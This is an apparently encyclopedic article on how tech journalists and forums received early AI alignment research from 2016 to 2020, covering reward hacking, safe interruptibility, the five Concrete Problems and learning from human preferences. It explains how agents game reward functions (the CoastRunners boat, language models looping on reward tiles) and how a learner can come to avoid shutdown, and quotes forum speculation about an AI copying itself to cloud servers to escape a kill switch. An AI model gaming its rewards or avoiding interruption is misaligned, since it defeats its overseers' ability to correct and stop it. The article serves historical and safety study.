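# How the tech press and online developer communities received early AI alignment proposals, 2016 to 2020

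## What was proposed between 2016 and 2020, and who was listening?

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Philosophers and a few technical authors had written about it for decades, mostly informally. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and a few universities turned it into training methods and test problems that engineers could try. Reporters wrote about some of these proposals, and programmers and researchers argued about them on public forums. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a system on people's choices between samples of its behaviour. It later became a standard step in building chatbots.

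### Reward functions and the boat race

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked, "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" An agent here is any program that takes actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated warehouse. They dealt with one agent serving one user, and left aside whose intentions should count and how to weigh one person's against another's.

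Most of the early proposals concern reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation of its surroundings and a reward, which is a number produced by a rule called the reward function. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to make the total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ a fixed number between 0 and 1. The reward function is easy to write for a board game, because winning is the goal and anyone can check who won, but tasks like answering email or running a business have no such score.

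Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot that, if rewarded for an office free of messes, might disable its own vision so that it finds none. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quoted a much older version of this worry from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that anyone relying on a machine they cannot easily interfere with should first make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want.

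The example that spread most widely came from a video game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in a December 2016 OpenAI blog post, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. Players of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, understand that they should finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

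The trained agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) introduced the notation R for the reward the agent receives and R* for a second score, hidden from the agent, that captures what the designers want. In CoastRunners, R counted targets, while R* would have counted finishing the race. The learning algorithm raised R as it was supposed to, so the mistake was made by the people who chose R.

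People could therefore react to the same video clip in two quite different ways. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observed that such behaviour is a good sign to someone testing learning algorithms, since the agent found a new way to reach the stated objective, but a failure to someone who wants the task done. A better algorithm can make the failure worse by finding an intricate shortcut that a weaker one would miss. The group had collected around 60 cases by then. Clark and Amodei themselves called the boat's behaviour harmless and amusing in a game, then drew the general lesson that people often cannot write down exactly what they want and use a measurable stand-in instead.

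Language models get stuck in similar loops. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the 2017 grid-world tests into text, including a miniature boat race with arrow tiles marking the circuit. Their prompts listed the available actions but not the goal. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, stepped onto one arrow tile, collected the reward, stepped back and repeated the move. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a Chinese model, completed laps. The likeness to 2016 is only partial, because circling the lagoon beat the human score, whereas GPT-5-mini's loop earned less reward than Qwen's laps (9.43 on average, against 24.07).

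### The proposals

Clark and Amodei suggested human demonstrations and human feedback as possible remedies, and several groups were already working on these and related ideas. One early concern was what happens when a person has to stop a machine that is still learning. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong defined a property that would keep an agent from learning to resist the stop button. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that had studied the dangers of advanced AI for years, announced their work in *New paper safely interruptible agents* on 1 June 2016. Five months later, the Berkeley group that had quoted Wiener analysed a related problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

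Other researchers worked on the reward function itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-written function with a reward model trained on human judgements. This works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addressed scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks too hard for a person to judge unaided. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) extended preference learning from games and simulated robots to text.

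| Date | Authors or title | Institution | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Orseau and Armstrong | Google DeepMind; Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; MIRI | Safe interruptibility: agents that learn neither to avoid nor to seek being stopped by a human |
| June 2016 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | UC Berkeley | A cooperative game in which the human knows the reward function and the robot has to learn it |
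| June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford, UC Berkeley | Five practical research problems concerning accidents in machine learning |
| November 2016 | *The Off-Switch Game* | UC Berkeley | A model of when a robot lets a person switch it off, and a case for robots that are uncertain about their objective |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI, DeepMind | Preference learning: a reward model trained on human comparisons of short video clips |
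| November 2017 | Leike and colleagues | DeepMind | A set of small grid-world tests for safety problems |
| May 2018 | Irving and colleagues | OpenAI | Debate: two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner |
| October 2018 | Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI | Iterated amplification: split hard tasks into easier ones and train a model on the combined result, repeatedly |
| November 2018 | Leike and colleagues | DeepMind | Recursive reward modelling: trained assistants help people evaluate harder tasks |
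| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | OpenAI | Preference learning applied to language models |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | OpenAI | Preference learning for summaries of Reddit posts |

A small circle of researchers wrote these eleven papers. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei each co-wrote six of them, so readers who followed the subject kept seeing the same names. OpenAI's 2019 decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages drew on the same concerns, but it was a publishing policy rather than a training method.

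### The public climate

When these papers appeared, the public had already heard a lot about dangerous AI, but very little of it was technical. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines more intelligent than people. On 2 August that year Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", a remark that opens the wiki chronology *Timeline of OpenAI* (2018).

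The disagreement among technology executives began in private. Metz (2018) reported in the *New York Times* article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* that Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, invited Musk to dinner in November 2014, where he and several colleagues tried without success to persuade Musk that he was wrong.

Money and institutions followed in 2015. In *The AI Wars*, Conn (2015) listed a safety conference in Puerto Rico, two open letters, $10 million from Musk for safety research, and the December launch of OpenAI as a non-profit with $1 billion in backing. Sam Altman, who became OpenAI's co-chair alongside Musk, had written in February that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI's founders had therefore linked it to the risk of human extinction before it published any safety research.

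Prominent machine-learning researchers were less impressed. At a symposium that coincided with OpenAI's launch, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about travel to Alpha Centauri. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, saw no reason why anyone would give a machine an instinct for self-preservation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and wanted the technical work to start early. Conn concluded that the panel disagreed mostly about when to begin, and even Ng said he was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that had organised the Puerto Rico conference and distributed Musk's money, so her account of a growing consensus deserves some caution.

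Amodei and colleagues wrote with this climate in mind. In June 2016 they noted that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent agents, and argued that one could discuss accidents productively without invoking such scenarios. The public argument continued in July 2017, about six weeks after the preference-learning paper appeared, when Zuckerberg called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" in a live video from his backyard and Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was "limited". The press also linked OpenAI's research to Musk. His name appears in about half of the press headlines about the laboratory collected in the *Timeline of OpenAI*, including those on a software toolkit, a video-game bot and simulated sumo wrestlers.

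### Four audiences

**The general technology press** writes for people who won't read the paper. In its June 2016 newsletter, MIRI (2016) named seven outlets that had covered Orseau and Armstrong's work, from BBC News and *Newsweek* to *Computerworld*, and described the coverage as "often hyperbolic". MIRI was not a neutral judge, since Armstrong was one of its research associates. The boat race shows in more detail how a technical example can change when it is retold for general readers. In June 2018, a year and a half after the blog post, Metz described it as something OpenAI had done "recently". He included the points, the spinning and the collisions, but left out that the game gives no points for getting round the course, which is why the boat behaved as it did. He presented the episode as a kind of unpredictability that raises grave concerns about superintelligence.

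**Hacker News** is a link-sharing and discussion site used mainly by programmers and start-up founders. It belongs to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran while he was co-chair of OpenAI. Users submit links, vote them up the front page, and comment on them, usually for a day or so. The link often leads to a news story or a company's blog post, so commenters may be reacting to a summary. The site sorts comments partly by votes but hides the count, so later readers can see which comments ranked high but not how many votes they got.

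**r/MachineLearning** is a Reddit forum for people who study or build machine learning systems. Posters tag their threads by type, such as D for discussion or R for research, and many research threads link directly to the paper. Users typically ask about baselines, how much computing a method needs, and whether a result is new. Students, hobbyists and working researchers all post there, mostly under pseudonyms.

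**LessWrong and the Alignment Forum** are linked sites where alignment researchers and interested amateurs debate the field's work. LessWrong dates from 2009; the Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and restricts posting to approved members. Researchers and their readers are in close contact here. Orseau and Armstrong's paper cites a post on a predecessor of the Alignment Forum for a technical example, and Christiano published many of his ideas on these sites or others discussed them there. Readers took the long-term danger seriously and asked whether a proposal would work on a very capable machine. In the LessWrong thread *Safely Interruptible Agents*, one commenter objected that an AI able to guess that its creators would install an off switch would try to work around as many kinds of switch as it could.

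### How far the record can be trusted

The most direct way to study reception is to compare an article or comment with the paper it discusses and check which of the paper's points appear in it. Comparing audiences is harder because they seldom discussed the same document. One exception is OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles published on 9 April 2018. The *Timeline of OpenAI* links to a thread about it on each of Hacker News, r/MachineLearning and LessWrong.

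Threads are fragile evidence because Reddit users can delete their comments years later and moderators remove others, leaving replies to text that no longer exists. A short thread may mean that readers did not care, or that somebody posted the link at a bad hour and few people saw it. Most readers of any forum write nothing, and those who comment tend to have a strong opinion or spare time. A thread can establish that somebody raised an objection on a certain date, but finding out how many engineers shared it takes something like a survey.

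Headlines need separate treatment because editors write them at most publications. The *Times* printed Metz's article under a second headline, "Moguls and Killer Robots". Both headlines contain the phrase "killer robots", which never appears in the article. Headlines also change after publication. The Next Web, a technology news site, wrote in the headline of its story on OpenAI's charter that the company intended to create "machines with real intelligence", but the story's web address contains the phrase "sentient machines", which suggests that an editor changed the original wording. A forum user who complained about hype may have been reacting to a headline that has since been replaced.

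Hindsight is the hardest of these problems to correct because it affects which remarks get quoted. In 2018, Metz recalled that LeCun had called a machine that could beat professionals at the board game Go unlikely. DeepMind unveiled one two weeks after LeCun's remark, in January 2016. The anecdote is memorable because LeCun turned out to be wrong, which Metz knew when writing. Similarly, now that preference learning is in everyday use, dismissive forum comments from 2017 look foolish and hopeful ones look wise, regardless of the reasons behind them. Quoting those reasons and the replies to each comment reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

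## How were two safety papers of June 2016 received?

Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruption came out at the start of June 2016, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed three weeks later. Both had authors at Google or at DeepMind, which Google owned, and both used an imaginary robot doing routine work to explain their ideas. Reporters presented the interruption paper as a story about a kill switch for rogue machines, but treated *Concrete Problems* as a sensible engineering agenda.

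### Why a learning agent may avoid being stopped

Orseau and Armstrong began with the example of a robot in a warehouse. It can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, set higher because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing.

If we ignore the unrewarded step of going out, carrying is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.6. Training that maximises reward will therefore produce a robot that stays inside and sorts boxes, even on dry days.

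The robot can end up there without any fear of death or survival instinct. The shutdown worked every time anyone used it, but the learner counted the person's interventions as part of the task and adjusted to them. In another setting, the same calculation could lead it to disable the button, which is the danger the abstract describes. CoastRunners was a different kind of failure because its reward function was wrong, whereas Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the designers had got the reward function right.

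Orseau and Armstrong warned in a footnote that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data, which might be an engineer's first idea, is likely to introduce a bias of its own. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on the same problem, discussed switching off learning whenever someone presses the button. If the press also ends the trial, the agent still collects less reward than in a full one.

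### What Orseau and Armstrong proved

Their solution has two parts. The first is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions instead of an event in its surroundings. An interruption scheme consists of a rule for when to interrupt, a policy for the agent to follow meanwhile (such as stepping back from the cliff or stopping), and a number θ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that an interruption takes effect once triggered.

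An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy converges to what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, even though people keep interrupting it during training. This must hold for any interruption rule and any override policy.

The change already helps in the warehouse. If the shutdown counts as part of the environment, the robot learns that carrying a box earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half. If the shutdown counts as an override, the 0 applies to a separate action, "shut down", and carrying keeps its value of 1.

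The second part concerns actions that lead to a place where an interruption may follow. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s. After every step the algorithm moves the relevant entry some way towards a target. If the agent earned reward r and arrived in state s′, the targets are:

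- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest value in the table for any action in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes next in s′)

Q-learning can therefore learn about the best policy while following a different one, which researchers call off-policy learning. Sarsa learns on-policy, so it evaluates what the agent actually does, including forced actions.

Orseau and Armstrong showed why this matters with a world of two states and a discount γ of 0.5. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, action a earns 1 again, but a person may interrupt by forcing action b, which earns 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, while always choosing b from the first state is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a is better.

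Now suppose that a person interrupts on half of the visits to the second state. Start from a table that holds the uninterrupted values, so that in the second state action a is worth 2 and action b is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The algorithms then compute these targets for taking action a in the first state:

| Algorithm | No interruption follows | An interruption follows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
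| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 1.75 |

Q-learning keeps the right value because it updates from the best next action, even when people force a different one. Sarsa's average of 1.75 is below the 1.8 it can get by staying put, and later interruptions lower the average further. Sarsa therefore settles on b, and the agent never enters the state where people would use the button to interrupt it.

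The modified algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, fixes this with a small change. When a person forces an action, the algorithm updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy. The target returns to 2, apart from the effect of the agent's occasional random exploration.

These long-run results assume a finite number of states and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. If every press of the button worked, the agent might never find out what lies beyond the point of interruption, so θ, the probability that a press works, has to start below 1 and rise slowly. One schedule the proof allows is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts steps and c is a constant no larger than 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent ignores about one press in seven after a thousand steps and one in fourteen after a million. A smaller c lowers both rates.

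Orseau and Armstrong also did not know whether all methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, could be made safe. Leike and colleagues later grouped one such family, policy-gradient methods, with Sarsa, as unsafe in their existing form but sometimes fixable with a simple change. A shutdown at 2 a.m. every night raises a separate problem, because the agent should prepare for it by leaving its work in good order. Orseau and Armstrong thought this might need a completely different solution.

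Some writers, including Bostrom, had argued that a superintelligent agent might resist being shut down because shutdown would reduce its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong gave a counterexample by proving that an idealised agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, could also be made safely interruptible. Reporters who connected the paper with superintelligence were following its introduction, which made the same connection.

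### The big red button in the press

The abstract describes a human operator who must now and then "press the big red button". Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* took its headline from that sentence. Other outlets used "kill switch", which does not appear in the paper. HotHardware's headline was *Google's DeepMind Is Developing An AI Kill Switch To Prevent A Skynet Apocalypse*, after the computer system that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. TechRadar's *Don't panic* announced a kill switch "for dangerous AI" and joked about a robot army marching on the world's capitals.

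The articles were mostly better than their headlines. HotHardware quoted the abstract at length, including the passage on an agent that learns to disable the button. In *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the World Economic Forum, Myers correctly explained that a machine stopped before it receives an expected reward may learn to avoid the interruption. Gizmodo opened with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking but said that the paper "doesn't get nearly so apocalyptic" and sticks to simple examples such as factory robots.

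Business Insider's article was the most accurate, although its headline was one of the most misleading. It reported that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, that Sarsa needs a modification, and that the status of other algorithms is unclear. HotHardware, TechRadar, Gizmodo and Myers named no algorithms. Business Insider could not interview the researchers, and it credited the paper to Orseau, Armstrong "and several others", although the paper had only two authors.

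Some articles got the idea itself wrong. TechRadar, crediting Engadget, said the main issue was AI that develops rewards its makers had not anticipated. In the paper, the reward is correct and stays the same throughout. TechCentral.ie's *Google DeepMind's kill switch research may ease AI fears* (2016) reasoned that if a machine could override its off button, people would need another way to regain control. That describes a backup switch, but Orseau and Armstrong had not designed any switch. Android Authority's *Google making it possible to securely stop AI robots from causing harm* (2016) was more careful and called the work "a kill switch of sorts". MIRI's complaint of hyperbole applies more to the headlines than to most of the articles' text.

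### What the forums made of it

Slashdot is an older technology discussion site where selected users score comments up to 5 and label them with words such as "Funny" or "Insightful". Its thread *Google Is Developing an AI Kill Switch* drew about 200 comments. The post linked to HotHardware's article, and the user who submitted it added that agents might learn to disable the switch and that the paper was about ways to prevent this.

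Many commenters joked about HAL, Skynet and Asimov's laws of robotics. The important objection, also made as a joke, was that a kill switch already exists. The commenter told Google that it is "called the breaker box" and that an invoice for this advice would follow, and the comment received the top score of 5. Another commenter could not see why anyone would build a software kill switch when a physical switch on the power and data lines would do. Others answered that the machine might have a battery, or might sign up for a free cloud-computing trial and copy itself there.

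Both sides were arguing about whether a switch would cut the power. In a more technical comment, also scored 5, one user complained of "too much fuss" and argued that present-day AI is built for narrow tasks, so engineers can keep the controls separate from the part that learns. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't solve the warehouse problem, because the robot there never touches its controls. It learns to stay indoors simply because trips outside earn less reward. Another user, in a low-scored comment, came closer to the paper's subject by suggesting that engineers would restore and restart an earlier version after each shutdown, and that the system might by chance learn to arrange its surroundings so that the same failure became more likely.

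On LessWrong, one reader told Armstrong that the press had described a button for turning off a rogue AI, while the paper seemed only to keep interruptions from distorting what an agent learns in training. Building an interruption that an AI would not try to avoid seemed to this reader a separate and harder problem. Another reader objected that the agent learns a biased picture of the world if θ rises too fast, and that the button is unsafe if θ rises too slowly, so nobody could rely on the button as a failsafe. A reply, evidently from Armstrong, granted that θ could not simply be set to 1, because the agent has to explore, and said that the two researchers were still working on the problem.

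MIRI presented the result as a new angle on corrigibility, an existing area of alignment research on how to build agents that let people correct them. In *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry last edited in February 2017, Yudkowsky called the paper "groundbreaking." The requirement, as he summarized it, is that an agent that people interrupt must not learn to avoid future interruptions. This is narrower than making a machine safe to switch off, and much narrower than the claims in the headlines.

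### A correction from other researchers

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues made the same complaint in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They cited three press reports and called the phrase "Google's big red button" misleading. "Installing a kill switch is no technical challenge", they wrote. The hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid being switched off.

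They illustrated the point with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and sometimes takes over to brake. Bob rides in the car behind and never intervenes. Adam's braking slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, accepting a small penalty in exchange for a faster trip. On a snowy day, Adam won't dare to brake even though his brake works perfectly.

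El Mhamdi and colleagues found that giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this, because each car also learns from the other's interruptions. If the agents can detect interruptions, they can ignore the affected steps when learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, agents that do this learn the same picture of how the world responds as they would have without interruptions.

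Their remark about kill switches was fair for a robot or a car, but it holds less well for the AI systems of 2026. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that strong systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull". Companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources those agents use. Installing the switch is now also a technical problem, closer to the one the Slashdot user with the free cloud trial had in mind.

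### Five problems and a cleaning robot

On 22 June 2016 Google published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a blog post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, by one of the paper's lead authors. Olah (2016) wrote in the post that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that concerns should rest on real machine-learning research. He called the paper's five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

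Amodei and colleagues illustrated all five with their office-cleaning robot:

1. Negative side effects: a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase that stands in its path.
2. Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no messes might cover them with something it can't see through.
3. Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a lost phone, and it can't stop to ask people about every object.
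4. Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
5. Distributional shift: habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" grouped its five problems by the source of the error. In the first two, the designer has written down the wrong objective. In the third, the designer knows the right objective, but checking it often enough is impractical. The last two can occur even with a correct objective, while the robot is still learning or when it meets conditions its training did not cover.

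For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed possible remedies and their flaws. One way to stop a robot from breaking a vase is to penalise it for any difference between the room's present and original states, but the robot would then also try to stop other people from changing anything. Comparing the room with what would have happened had the robot done nothing is better, but "nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do damage. A third idea is to limit the robot's influence, using a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. That measure doesn't reflect the size of the effects, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit.

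The same discussion mentions the shutdown problem in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right", though the paper that made news three weeks earlier was almost entirely about that problem.

In an interview for the Future of Life Institute that August, Amodei said that ordinary failures had drawn him to the subject (Conn, 2016, *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety*). Speech recognisers that did very well on clear American speech failed on accented or noisy speech, and Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing thought-provoking, but wanted to study problems that he could test on existing systems. He called this a tactical disagreement with people who worried about the long term. He thought that reward hacking or side effects in a system more powerful than people would lead to the kind of scenario that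 Bostrom described.

### How readers took the five problems

The trade press largely repeated Google's own framing. Two days after the announcement, Crowe (2016), in *Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns*, contrasted the paper with "doom-and-gloom conversations about the future of the human race". Science Space Robots, a small news blog, went further than Google in *Google Identifies Five Potential Robot Safety Problems* (2016), calling the problems "far more urgent and pressing" than the fear that AI might wipe out humanity, though Olah had just called them minor for the time being.

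In the interview with Conn, Amodei said that the reaction had been more positive than he expected. He thought journalists had understood the paper well and written headlines like "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns". He was especially pleased that Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had argued publicly against long-term fears, told a reporter that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei explained that sceptics had objected to vagueness, and now they had problems specific enough to write a paper about. He also said he had met nobody who thought such problems should be ignored. Amodei co-wrote the paper, so he was not an impartial judge of its reception. Seth Baum, a risk researcher who was interviewing him, suggested that the bigger difficulty might be engineers who agree politely and go back to what they were doing.

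Independent readers did praise the same quality. In 2017 the developer blogger Adrian Colyer reviewed the paper problem by problem for programmers and wrote, "There's no sensationalism here". He added that his readers could surely think of measures in their own organisations that stopped working once they became targets. Course notes from Simon Fraser University in Canada, titled *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, introduce the paper by contrasting it with worries about superintelligence that strike many people as "more science-fiction than science". In the LessWrong thread *Concrete problems in AI safety*, one commenter was glad that the examples were unlike the *Terminator* films, because some people might then take them more seriously. The short discussion then moved on to whether anyone could confine a superintelligent program to a sealed computer.

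The best engineering criticism came from readers of the blog Boing Boing, where the novelist Cory Doctorow had compared the paper to a cross between a parenting manual and a management book. In the forum thread *Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers*, one commenter asked why a robot moving boxes into a flat should optimise anything, when a "good enough" plan would do. The commenter added that small savings do add up in a warehouse, but that the operator there would clear the floor of hazards first. The same commenter compared robots with inexperienced workers, whom employers protect with procedures, a tidy workplace and an instruction to call the manager when something goes wrong.

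That answers the vase example quite well, but it is a weaker answer to the trend towards autonomous systems in complicated places that nobody can tidy in advance, which worried Amodei and colleagues. It is still an argument about how to design robots, which few of the Slashdot commenters had offered. The first reply on Boing Boing, though, mentioned "baby Skynet", and somebody later recommended sticking to sexbots.

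### Why the two papers fared differently

Much of the difference comes from the texts reporters had. The abstract was the easiest part of the interruption paper to quote, and HotHardware, TechRadar, Business Insider and TechCentral.ie all quoted its sentence about the big red button. The paper's warehouse robot appears only after the abstract and is followed by pages of proofs. For the second paper, Google supplied a short blog post with five examples in plain English. The post opened with a complaint about speculation, which Crowe and Science Space Robots both quoted. The warehouse robot was as mundane as the second paper's cleaning robot, but only the cleaning robot was in the announcement.

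The papers' content also affected their reception. A reporter can easily misdescribe a theorem about stopping agents as a device that Google has built, but it is harder to exaggerate five open questions that way because they don't present an invention.

Google's name explains little of the difference in coverage, since it appeared in articles about both papers. The interruption paper's connection to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute probably had more effect. Armstrong worked at the institute, which Bostrom directed, and Business Insider and Gizmodo both filled out their articles with Bostrom's predictions about superintelligence, although he had not co-written the paper. Sober publicity was not enough to prevent the kill-switch stories, since the university's own announcement, Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, had a title as calm as Olah's.

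Many AI researchers were also ready to welcome a paper that set superintelligence aside. Conn watched that summer's White House symposia on AI and noticed how often speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, an attendee's account of another meeting, reports a general belief there that long-term human control of AI was not a serious issue. Google publicly encouraged the same attitude. Crowe's *Google: 'Stop Freaking Out' About AI* (2016) covered an opinion piece that the company placed in *Fortune* a week after the five problems appeared.

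Two papers are too few to separate these causes. The order of publication may also have helped the second paper, because Google's call for less speculation came just after three weeks of jokes about Skynet. Researchers kept the metaphor that had caused the trouble. When DeepMind published its grid-world tests in November 2017, Leike and colleagues introduced safe interruptibility as a case of the "red button problem".

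## How did reporters and forums take learning from human preferences in 2017?

Christiano and colleagues published their paper on preference learning in June 2017, a year after *Concrete Problems*. This time reporters had a working system to write about, and a video of a simulated one-legged robot doing backflips. DeepMind announced the work on 12 June in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) followed a day later. Both posts described failures as well as successes, but reporters mostly left the failures out, and several presented the method as protection against a robot uprising.

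### How the method works

The method suits tasks that people can judge but can't easily demonstrate or put into a rule. Nobody can show a one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but most people can tell which of two clips looks more like one. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts in a game or simulation. A reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to raise the total. The agent never sees the game's own score.
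2. From time to time, the software shows a person two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the software drops the pair.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the choices people have made so far. The agent learns from the updated scores, its behaviour changes, and the new behaviour supplies the next clips.

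Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than numerical scores. The researchers preferred clips to single frames because people need a moment to understand what they are seeing, and a slightly longer clip makes better use of that time.

Training the reward model requires a link between rewards, which are numbers, and choices, which are not. The researchers assumed that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B depends on the total reward that the model gives each clip:

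P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps in clip A, R_B is the same sum for clip B, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Suppose clip A shows the robot tipping backwards as it jumps, and clip B shows it hopping on the spot. Each clip has only four steps here, to keep the sums short. The reward model scores the steps in clip A at 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, for a total of 2, and those in clip B at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), which is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent.

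The person then chooses, and the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picks B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training raises the scores for behaviour like that in B and lowers them for behaviour like that in A. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip.

People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is obviously better. If R_A were 10 points higher than R_B and somebody picked B by mistake, the formula would produce a penalty of about 10, enough for one mistake to distort the model. The researchers therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. This keeps the model from giving any choice a probability below 5 percent, so the penalty for the same mistake falls to about 3.

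The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of people's choices and averaged the models' scores. They then showed people the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked less well than picking pairs at random.

### What the agents learned

The researchers first tried tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward.

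Training on 5,500 comparisons from people gave mixed results across the seven Atari games. In Enduro, a driving game in which a learner rarely overtakes anyone by chance, the agent did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. In Q*bert, it never learned to finish the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike and colleagues were blunter in their blog post than in the paper, writing that the method "failed to work at all" in Q*bert and Breakout. The paper reported substantial improvement in Breakout, although the agent did worse than with ordinary training. Each result with human feedback came from a single training run, so luck may account for some of the differences between games.

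The backflip tested the method on a task with no existing reward function. A person spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, while the robot got about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI said its researchers had also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant. The team also taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg and the Enduro agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

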